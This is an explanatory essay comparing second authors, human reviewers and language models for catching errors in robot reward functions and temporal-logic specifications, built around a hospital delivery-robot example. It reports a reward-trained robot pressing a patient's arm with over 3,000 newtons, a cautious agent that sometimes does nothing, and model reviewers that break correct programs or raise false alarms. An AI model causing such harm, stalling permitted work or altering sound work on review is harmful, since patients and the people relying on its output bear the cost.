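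Adding the two rewards together has other problems. It gives more influence to the author who happens to write larger numbers, and it can favour an outcome that neither reward would have led to alone. In one of their examples, a robot following either reward would end up in a state with a certain feature, but one following the sum picks a state without it. For instance, two authors' rewards might each have the robot keep a fire door clear, while the sum has it park in front of the door.

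Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), works with behaviour instead of numbers:

1. Pick a random proportion, such as 30%.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which the agent follows the first reward 30% of the time and the second reward otherwise.
3. Find a single reward that would explain the whole set.
4. Repeat with other proportions to get a range of plausible rewards.

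They proved that an agent following any reward in this range earns at least as much true reward as it would by following the worse of the two original rewards. No way of combining the rewards could guarantee more. The hospital gets a much stronger guarantee from people who resolve every disagreement correctly, because their result is at least as good as the better draft. But MIRD can run when nobody is available to say which author is right.

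The drawback is that the agent becomes more cautious. In the tests, it was supposed to avoid actions that would prevent it from later pursuing a reward it still considered plausible. When one reward favoured cake and the other toast, the right plan was to make dough, which both need, and then stop. MIRD handled this better than simpler methods, but sometimes the agent did nothing. Similarly, the delivery robot might carry the antibiotic as far as the ward and call someone, which is sensible if a nurse answers but dangerous otherwise.

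A second version, MIRD-IF, allows for the possibility that each author got some of the weights right. It considers every combination of the two authors' weights, so it keeps more options open. In one test, both reward functions gave a small reward for pasta, though each gave a much larger one for another dish. MIRD used the flour for dough, which made pasta impossible, while MIRD-IF left the flour alone. Leaving it alone helps only if Alice wanted pasta.

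MIRD keeps any aspect of behaviour that both rewards lead to, which Krasheninnikov and colleagues note is a problem when that behaviour is undesirable. If two authors both forgot the sleeping patients, the robot would have no uncertainty about going in. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the method only in a toy kitchen environment, and nobody has shown that it works for a real robot with rewards written by independent authors.

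### Writing and reading temporal logic

People can also write an objective as formulas in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The notation removes many ambiguities of English, but people make mistakes when they use it. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (*Little Tricky Logic*, 2022) began studying these mistakes after two of the researchers heard a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained an error, and neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed.

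Greenman and colleagues tested two classes of university students and a group of researchers, most of whom worked on formal methods. For each question, participants translated an English sentence into a formula, translated a formula into English, or decided whether a short sequence of events satisfied a formula. The last row of the table counts only answers in which they identified a misconception, so the true error rates may be higher.

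| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a formula from an English sentence | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| Judge whether a sequence fits a formula | 12% wrong | 3% wrong | 14% wrong |

People made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. This favours review, because a reader who understands a formula correctly may notice that it is the wrong one. The advantage is smaller if the reader and the writer share a misconception.

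The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out "always", and people made the same error when reading them. Without "always", the formula for "if patients are asleep, stay out" applies only at the moment the robot starts up. An author who assumes "always" is implied will leave it out, and a reviewer who assumes the same will approve the formula. This misconception contributed to about a third of the students' wrong formulas and nearly half of the researchers'.

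Students also misread "until". In this logic, "the robot waits until a nurse answers" is true only if a nurse eventually answers. About half of the students in the larger class missed this at least once. Someone who misses it would think the formula allowed for a night when no nurse answers.

Another error gives a rough idea of how often two authors make exactly the same mistake. Asked to write that a light is on at exactly one moment, some people wrote that it is eventually on and never on again, which allows it to have been on any number of times before. Twelve of the 57 students misused "eventually" in this way, as did two formal methods researchers. If one student made the mistake, another picked at random had a 20% chance of having made it too. That is close to the 22% estimated from PODS, the reactor experiment, but it describes an error that stood out because it was common.

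Some of the wrong formulas were reasonable. For "Blue will turn on", some students wrote that the light is off now and comes on later, while the intended answer allowed it to be on already. In the larger class, 18 answers were correct under a different reading of the English. Greenman and colleagues reworded some questions before testing the researchers, and only one of the researchers' answers was of this kind. For the hospital, two formulas that differ for this reason would reveal an ambiguous sentence in the brief. A reviewer with a single formula might read the sentence the same way as the formula's author and miss the ambiguity.

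### Checking whether a specification is good enough

A reviewer has to understand each formula and also judge, which is harder, whether a system could satisfy the whole specification and still do something bad. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, using signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that can also express times and measurements. Their 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. If not, they had to say whether this was because no plan could meet it or because some permitted plan would lose.

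People were right 45% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. They did much better on valid specifications than on invalid ones, which allowed the blue team to lose. Half of the specifications were valid and people judged more than half of those correctly, so they must have been right about fewer than roughly 40% of the invalid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. A hospital reviewer could similarly imagine one successful delivery and approve the specification.

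Presenting the formulas in English or as a decision tree did not significantly improve accuracy, although people preferred the English. Participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) later tried to improve people's checking through active learning, a standard teaching method.

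Siu and colleagues also proposed showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid, to counter the tendency to approve whatever is in front of them. This is a good argument for comparing drafts, and it doesn't depend on how many errors their writers share. A head nurse who reads a single draft that just says "stay out" may accept it, but is more likely to think about urgent medicine if another draft mentions it. The proposal is untested, and it assumes that at least one draft is right.

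### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

Much recent work lets people judge a system's behavior instead of reading its objective. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a user labels example runs as acceptable or not. Each label eliminates every candidate temporal logic formula that disagrees with it, and the method can start from millions of candidates. The user needs to know how the system should behave but not how to write the formulas.

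The hospital could use the same idea to compare two authors' drafts. A program could look for a night on which the drafts lead to different behaviour and ask a nurse which behaviour is right, so that a short question about a patient replaces an argument about wording. Resolving disagreements is half the cost of a second author in the hospital example, so this could help extra authors more than it helps reviewers.

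Similar tools exist for checking a single reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward matches a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour. Nurses could say which of two nights went better, and the hospital could check whether the draft ranked them the same way. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the stated preferences aren't what the person really believes.

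*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a search for test environments likely to expose a bad reward function. In one, a self-driving car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, a situation that a simple measure of difficulty would have rated easy. Choosing environments this way led to better reward functions than choosing them at random or by difficulty, but the designers in the experiment were simulated.

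People are not always good judges of behaviour either. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares programs in which language models write and revise rewards. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained robots and rated whether each had done its task and whether it had moved naturally. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for success but only 0.54 for naturalness. People who agree on what a robot should achieve may therefore still disagree about how it should do so, which is largely what the night-ward conflict is about.

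The recordings also left out important facts. The ratings of success had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's own score on simple manipulation tasks, but 0.36 on tasks where a robot assists a patient. One robot that scored well at scratching an itch pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Reviewers can't see force in a video, so the hospital would have to give them measurements too.

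Human reviewers found problems that a vision-language model, used as an automatic judge, had missed. The model had scored recordings in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some written task descriptions were wrong.

### Rough values for the hospital

These studies provide rough values for the break-even rule, under which a second author is worth paying for only if the two authors' errors are weakly enough correlated, given the share of errors that review misses. Suppose the hospital's author gets 28 of a hundred formulas wrong, like the researchers in Greenman and colleagues' study, and each reviewer misses 60% of the errors, which roughly fits the results of Siu and colleagues. The 60% may be slightly too high, since some of Siu and colleagues' participants rejected a bad specification but gave the wrong reason.

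If four reviewers tend to miss the same errors as much as the student teams in the railway experiment did, together they will miss about 30% of the errors. With an error correlation of 0.25, two authors will both be wrong on 12.9 of the hundred formulas. The rule assumes that they always write the same wrong formula in these cases, but the mistakes in Greenman and colleagues' study were of many kinds, so the last column below assumes that two wrong formulas match only half the time. The second row assumes that people get one in ten corrections or decisions wrong.

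| | Four reviewers | Second author, wrong formulas always match | Second author, wrong formulas match half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors nobody notices | 8.4 | 12.9 | 6.4 |
| Errors from wrong decisions | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Total | 10.4 | 15.9 | 10.1 |

Review is clearly better than having a second author write an independent specification if wrong formulas always match, and the two options are about equal if wrong formulas match half the time. Nobody has measured how often they match. Even the equal result overstates the value of a second author, because people would have to settle about 37 disagreements, far more than the 13.5 assumed in the original estimate.

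The miss rate is just as uncertain. If a reviewer missed only 15% of the errors, which is the share of formulas that researchers misread, one reviewer would leave about four unnoticed and do much better than a second author. That rate could be realistic for a formula that only lacks "always". The higher miss rate seems more appropriate for the night ward, where each rule looks fine and the problem appears only when someone works out what the rules allow together.

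These figures don't apply directly to professional teams, because the participants worked alone on unfamiliar toy problems, mostly for an hour or two, and many were students. Greenman and colleagues' participants answered abstract questions without the software that normally checks formulas. Siu and colleagues declined to predict how people would perform on real robots, where users have more experience and mistakes have worse consequences. Professionals with tools would probably write fewer wrong formulas and miss fewer errors. However, a larger proportion of their remaining errors might be the same from person to person, as seems to have happened with the experienced programmers in PODS.

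The tasks were also easier than the hospital's in that the researchers always knew the right answer and usually told the participants what the system should achieve. The measured errors are therefore mostly failures to express or check a known goal. They are little help in estimating how often an author at the hospital doesn't know what the nurses would want at three in the morning.

A direct comparison would not be very expensive, because some of the material already exists. Ratner and colleagues' grid-world participants all worked on the same five environments, so someone could combine rewards from five different people, one per environment, and test whether they did better than five from one person. Booth and colleagues have published the data from their study, in which 30 experts each spent an hour on the same task. Researchers could have new experts spend an hour reviewing and correcting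 some of those rewards, have other experts settle the differences between two of the original rewards, and compare the results.

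## Studies of language models as additional authors and reviewers

A second human author costs the hospital about as much as the first, but a language model can write another draft for very little money, so the hospital could order fifty. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often models make the same mistakes and how much time people need to settle the differences between the drafts.

### The missile experiment with coding agents

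In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Javier Ron, Benoit Baudry and Martin Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of students. A coding agent is a language model combined with software that lets it write, run and correct programs on its own. The researchers gave the original missile specification to five agent systems running a total of 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations of agent, model and language.

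Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Twelve of the others never produced the required program, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 if failures had been independent. A comparison with all 17,296 possible groups of three programs shows that voting still helped.

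| | Single programs | Groups of three that vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per million inputs | 387 | 131 |
| Share that never failed | 56% | 68% |
| 99th percentile of failures | 6,004 | 419 |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

Most of the faulty programs went wrong on two of the fifteen conditions, both of which test whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method uses the smallest circle that encloses the three points. Many agents instead used the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles are the same if no angle of the triangle exceeds 90 degrees. But if the points lie almost in a line, the circumcircle can be much larger than the smallest enclosing circle, so the program wrongly outputs that they don't fit.

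Two other conditions exposed an ambiguity in the specification. Both depend on whether the angle formed by three echoes differs from a straight line by more than some margin. A program can measure the inner angle and compare it with 180 degrees minus the margin, or measure the outer angle and compare it with 180 degrees plus the margin. The two methods always agree in exact arithmetic, but the specification's rule for comparing numbers allows a tolerance that grows with their size, so the methods can disagree in very close cases. The reference program used the inner angle, and some programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the outer one. The experiment counted those programs as wrong, although the specification doesn't prescribe a method.

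### Two readings of the gain from voting

A simple explanation fits the published counts almost exactly. Eighteen of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, apparently because of the circle mistake, and a vote failed on those inputs whenever the group included at least two of the eighteen, as 31% of groups did. Voting masked nearly all the other failures, including about 10,000 by the worst program.

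Voting helps a buyer who can't tell good programs from bad ones, because it cuts the average number of failures to a third and rules out the worst outcomes.

But the worst program caused 56% of all failures. Without it, the average for single programs falls from 387 to 173, while the average for groups falls only from 131 to 123, so voting reduces failures by a factor of 1.4 instead of 3. This program failed on about 1% of inputs, so another thousand random tests would almost certainly have exposed it. Ten thousand tests would also have rejected nearly every program with the circle mistake. A single program that passed them would fail about four times per million inputs on average, far less often than the voted groups.

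The hospital has no trusted program to test its specification against, but it could compare drafts. Only about 5% of groups have the circle mistake in all three programs, so investigating every disagreement could reveal the mistake far more often than a vote would mask it.

Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering data, set the new results beside those from 1986 in *Reliability via N-version programming?*

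| Programs | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

Jones's counts for the agents differ slightly from the published ones, but both include far more joint failures than chance would produce. He noted that the agents' programs seem much more reliable than the students'. He doubted that this showed an advantage over human programmers in general, because later studies with people also found much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

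The 48 programs together had 3.7 times as many joint failures as chance would predict, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. The lower ratio is a misleading sign of independence because the worst program failed so often that it would have coincided with others many times by chance, which raises the expected number. Without that program, there would still be 429 joint failures where chance would predict about 31, a ratio of about 14. If one agent's program had the circle mistake, another picked at random had it 36% of the time (17 in 47), three times the rate for the most widely shared mistake in 1986.

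### How often different models make the same error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

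More recent models follow the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better and calculated the correlation between the models' errors. On one dataset, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Three such judges provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The correlation was 0.20 among five smaller open-weight models, and only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

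If the hospital paired a leading model with a weak one, their errors would be more independent, but the weak model would make many more of them. The open-weight models were wrong about 34% of the time. If authors had these error rates and correlations, comparing two leading models' drafts would catch 3.2 of the first draft's eight errors and leave people about 6.5 disagreements to settle, or two per error caught. With a weak second author, comparison would catch 4.4 errors but produce about 35 disagreements, or eight per error caught.

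Repeated answers from the same model are hardly independent. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Repeated answers from one model had a typical correlation close to 1, and a vote among three of them was almost no better than a single answer. For open-weight models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.6. These figures measure correlation in a hidden tendency to err rather than in the errors themselves, so they are higher than the ρ in the break-even rule. At an error rate of 20%, 0.6 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.37. In Li and Hai's simplest model of voting, an unlimited number of such voters would still be wrong 14% of the time.

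Some groups of models do worse than their best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 91%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. But on 98% of the questions, at least one model was right, so a lawyer who looked into the disagreements could do much better than the vote.

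The evidence on programs is slightly more favourable. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* covers 224 problems and twelve models. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and groups of five 44%. The share fell below 30% when a group used only one model.

An organisation could try to choose models whose errors are less alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed the raw text of 38 models' answers to open-ended questions, separately and in pairs, to measure how much structure each pair shared. In separate tests, the pairs that shared the least structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs that shared the most. Differences in the meaning of the open-ended answers were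 almost unrelated to this agreement. The association with shared structure was modest, but measuring it requires no answer key, so the hospital could do so before choosing models to write its specifications.

### Models that write the same specification several times

Models that write good programs still often write wrong specifications. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) reports that only a third to a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. GPT-5.5 wrote valid syntax much more often than two other models, but its overall share of correct specifications was only slightly higher.

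Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, show how repeated drafting can go wrong. A model wrote 30 formal specifications of one task, which was to find the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or return −1 if there is none. Five were correct, but eight shared a mistake that allowed −1 even when such a place existed, so choosing the most common version would have selected an incorrect specification.

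To make such repetition less likely, Dai and colleagues built two small artificial languages for each task from pieces of the model's first attempts. Both languages could express those attempts, but only through differently structured formulas. The model wrote the specification in each language, and the method accepted a result only if a solver, a logical proof program, proved two versions equivalent.

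Depending on the model and the set of tasks, 38% to 76% of the accepted specifications were correct, compared with 11% to 51% for the most common version. Much of this gain came from abstaining, as the method accepted a specification for only 30% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones. *NoTB* (2026) describes the same trade-off in hardware design, where requiring agreement among more model families reduces the number of accepted designs but increases confidence in each.

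Dai and colleagues also measured how often two wrong specifications are wrong in the same way, which the estimate for human-written formulas did not include. For pairs from one model in an ordinary formal language, the rate was 25% on the easier tasks and 10% on the harder ones. The two artificial languages reduced these rates to 22% and 6%.

This favors comparing drafts. In the earlier estimate for temporal logic, a second author left about ten errors, as did four reviewers, if wrong formulas matched half the time. If they matched a quarter of the time, the second author would leave about seven. But the measured match rates are probably too low for this estimate, because they describe whole specifications, which can be wrong in more ways than a single requirement can.

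Some disagreements between drafts can't be settled from the task description. One task asked whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but didn't say what should happen if the second word was empty. For that case, eight of ten drafts in one artificial language made the answer false, while all ten in the other made it true. Although the drafts in each language largely agreed, only the person who wanted the program could say which answer was right.

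Human and model authors may also differ often. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) compared human and model specifications for 29 problems and found only nine pairs provably equivalent. The other 20 pairs don't necessarily contain errors, but someone would have to check them.

When the specifications are reward functions, automatic tuning is another way to respond to disagreement. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025) samples many reward functions from a model, treats parts that appear in only a few of them as uncertain, and gives rewards with many uncertain parts more rounds of tuning. This uses computing time instead of people's time, but more tuning can't show what the nurses would want at three in the morning.

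### Several models reading one specification

Cheap redundant programs can also help a hospital that pays for only one specification. Monperrus (2026), in *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, suggests giving a specification to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave alike. If they don't, the text may be ambiguous. The hospital then gets some of the careful reading that NASA's twenty teams provided, without paying for twenty teams.

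AI developers write specifications for how their models should behave, and the principles in them can conflict much as the hospital's rules do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a larger test, which checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification. Frequent violations were 5 to 13 times as common as usual in scenarios on which the models strongly disagreed, and many of these scenarios revealed direct conflicts between principles.

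The hospital could generate thousands of hypothetical nights and ask several models what the robot should do on each. If one model sends the robot in with the antibiotic and another keeps it outside, the head nurse can review that case. But if every model takes "do not enter" literally, the conflict stays hidden.

### Models as reviewers

Models can also search a specification for errors, but many of their reports are false alarms. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) reports that when models were given a whole AI specification and asked to find inconsistencies, none of the ones they reported held up. The most precise of the simpler methods was right in one report out of eight. In most of the false reports, the model had overlooked an exception, an example or a priority rule elsewhere in the text.

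A better method looked at related rules together and reported a problem only when there was a specific situation, an argument that no response could satisfy the rules, and an argument that nothing else in the text resolved the conflict. It cost $11.12 for each confirmed inconsistency, which is cheap if the inconsistency would otherwise cause a robot to fail in use. Asking for more explanation may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that detailed prompts can lead models to report errors in correct code.

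*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. Claude wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude found 43% of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The result is also uncertain because repeated sets of Claude's reviews found between 29 and 56 errors, and a program of unknown accuracy matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors.

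The reviewers were worst at finding omissions. Depending on the model, one review found 33% to 53% of the planted contradictions but only 14% to 21% of the missing functions. If each of the hospital's four reviewers found 14% of omissions, they would find omissions about as often as a second author would.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) shows that models often leave a mistake in their own output uncorrected, even though they correct the same mistake when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this happened 64.5% of the time on average across fourteen open models, and that adding the word "Wait" reduced the rate by 89%.

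Since such a small prompt can help so much, the model must often be able to recognise the error. But in Song's experiment, reviews in a new session were barely better than reviews in the original conversation. A new session should help because the draft no longer appears as the model's own output, but it can't remove a misconception that the model has in every conversation.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review and rewrite their own and each other's programs on 116 programming tasks. The reviewers could not run the programs.

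| Author and reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Right programs broken | Correct before review | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 72% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5, reviewed by itself | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 72% | 84% |
| Claude, reviewed by itself | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91% | 91% |
| Claude, reviewed by GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91% | 83% |

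The miss rate therefore ranges from 21% to 70%, depending on the author and the reviewer. Each reviewer fixed only three of Claude's ten wrong programs, which suggests that the few errors a good author leaves can be hard for any model to detect. The break-even rule also assumes that review adds no errors, but GPT-5.5 broke more than four times as many of Claude's programs as it fixed. The hospital should therefore let a model reviewer propose changes but not make them.

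The cheapest good option was to use the better author, Claude, without a reviewer. Claude's unreviewed programs cost 23 cents each and were right 91% of the time, compared with 44 cents and 90% for GPT-5.5's programs with Claude's review.

Giving human reviewers a model as an assistant doesn't always help either. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 students looked for wording problems and contradictions in requirements, once with ChatGPT and once without. With ChatGPT, they scored about 8% lower on detection and weren't significantly faster. The difference is uncertain, and the students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are now old models. Students who started with ChatGPT also improved less between the two sessions, so a hospital that wants its nurses to become good reviewers might have them read the draft without a model first.

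### When drafts are free but decisions are not

Once models write the drafts, the main cost of another author is paying people to settle disagreements. In the hospital example, a second author cost as much as four reviewers, with half the money going to writing and half to settling 13.5 disagreements. If the writing is free, a second draft costs only as much as two reviewers, who miss 46% of the errors, whereas four miss 25%. The limit on ρ in the break-even rule therefore rises from 0.17 to 0.40. The example's correlation of 0.25 is below the new limit, so a second draft is the better use of the money. It leaves 3.25 errors, compared with 4.6 for two reviewers.

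Authors whose errors are more correlated also disagree less, which saves time. At the error correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models, two drafts with ten errors each would share six errors and disagree on about eight requirements. Even if the drafts were free, settling those disagreements would take slightly more time than one reviewer would and leave about as many errors.

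To make the comparison easier to follow, the table shows how many decisions the hospital gives up for each further error it removes, using the original mix of easy and hard requirements. At the example's prices, one human reviewer costs as much as settling about seven disagreements.

| | Decisions per error removed by adding a free draft | Decisions per error removed by adding a human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
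| First addition | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Third | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| Fourth | 10 | 8.0 |

The first extra draft and the first reviewer are equally good value, but each additional draft or reviewer helps less, so the hospital should buy some of both. Four reviewers would leave 2.5 errors. For the same price, the hospital could compare two drafts and then have two reviewers check the result, which would leave about 2.0. Ordering fifty drafts would be a mistake because, even if their errors were no more correlated than in the example, at least one draft would be wrong on about 93 of the hundred requirements, and people would have to think through nearly the whole specification themselves.

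The table leaves out harmless disagreements, where both drafts are acceptable. If these were as common as disagreements that reveal an error, the first extra draft would require four decisions per error instead of two, and four reviewers for the same money would leave fewer errors than comparing drafts would. The table also leaves out the reviewers' false alarms. Model reviewers are nearly free too, but they also raise false alarms. In Song's experiment, only about 30% of their comments matched a planted error, so people would have to consider roughly three comments for each planted error found, although some of the other comments may have pointed to real problems.

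*Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) provides a rare measurement, from medical records, of what people gain by checking disputed items first. People overturned 40% of the model-written labels in the disputed group and 12% in the agreed group, so they examined about two and a half disputed labels for each correction, but more than eight agreed ones. Checking the disputed labels first is sensible, but checking only those would have missed the errors in the agreed group.

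Better tools could reduce the effort each decision takes. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates English instructions into temporal logic and asks the user only when it is uncertain. The system reached 99% accuracy while asking for help in 4% of cases, though on instructions similar to those used to calibrate it. In a small preliminary study of rules in the SLEEC notation, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that a model's suggestions cut the average time to fix an error by 63%. With that saving, even a third extra draft would take less effort per error removed than a second human reviewer.

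But quick decisions help only if they are right, and a suggestion can be persuasive but wrong about what a ward needs at night. If the model that wrote the drafts also advises the head nurse, it can repeat a misconception from the drafts in its advice and lead her to include it in the specification.
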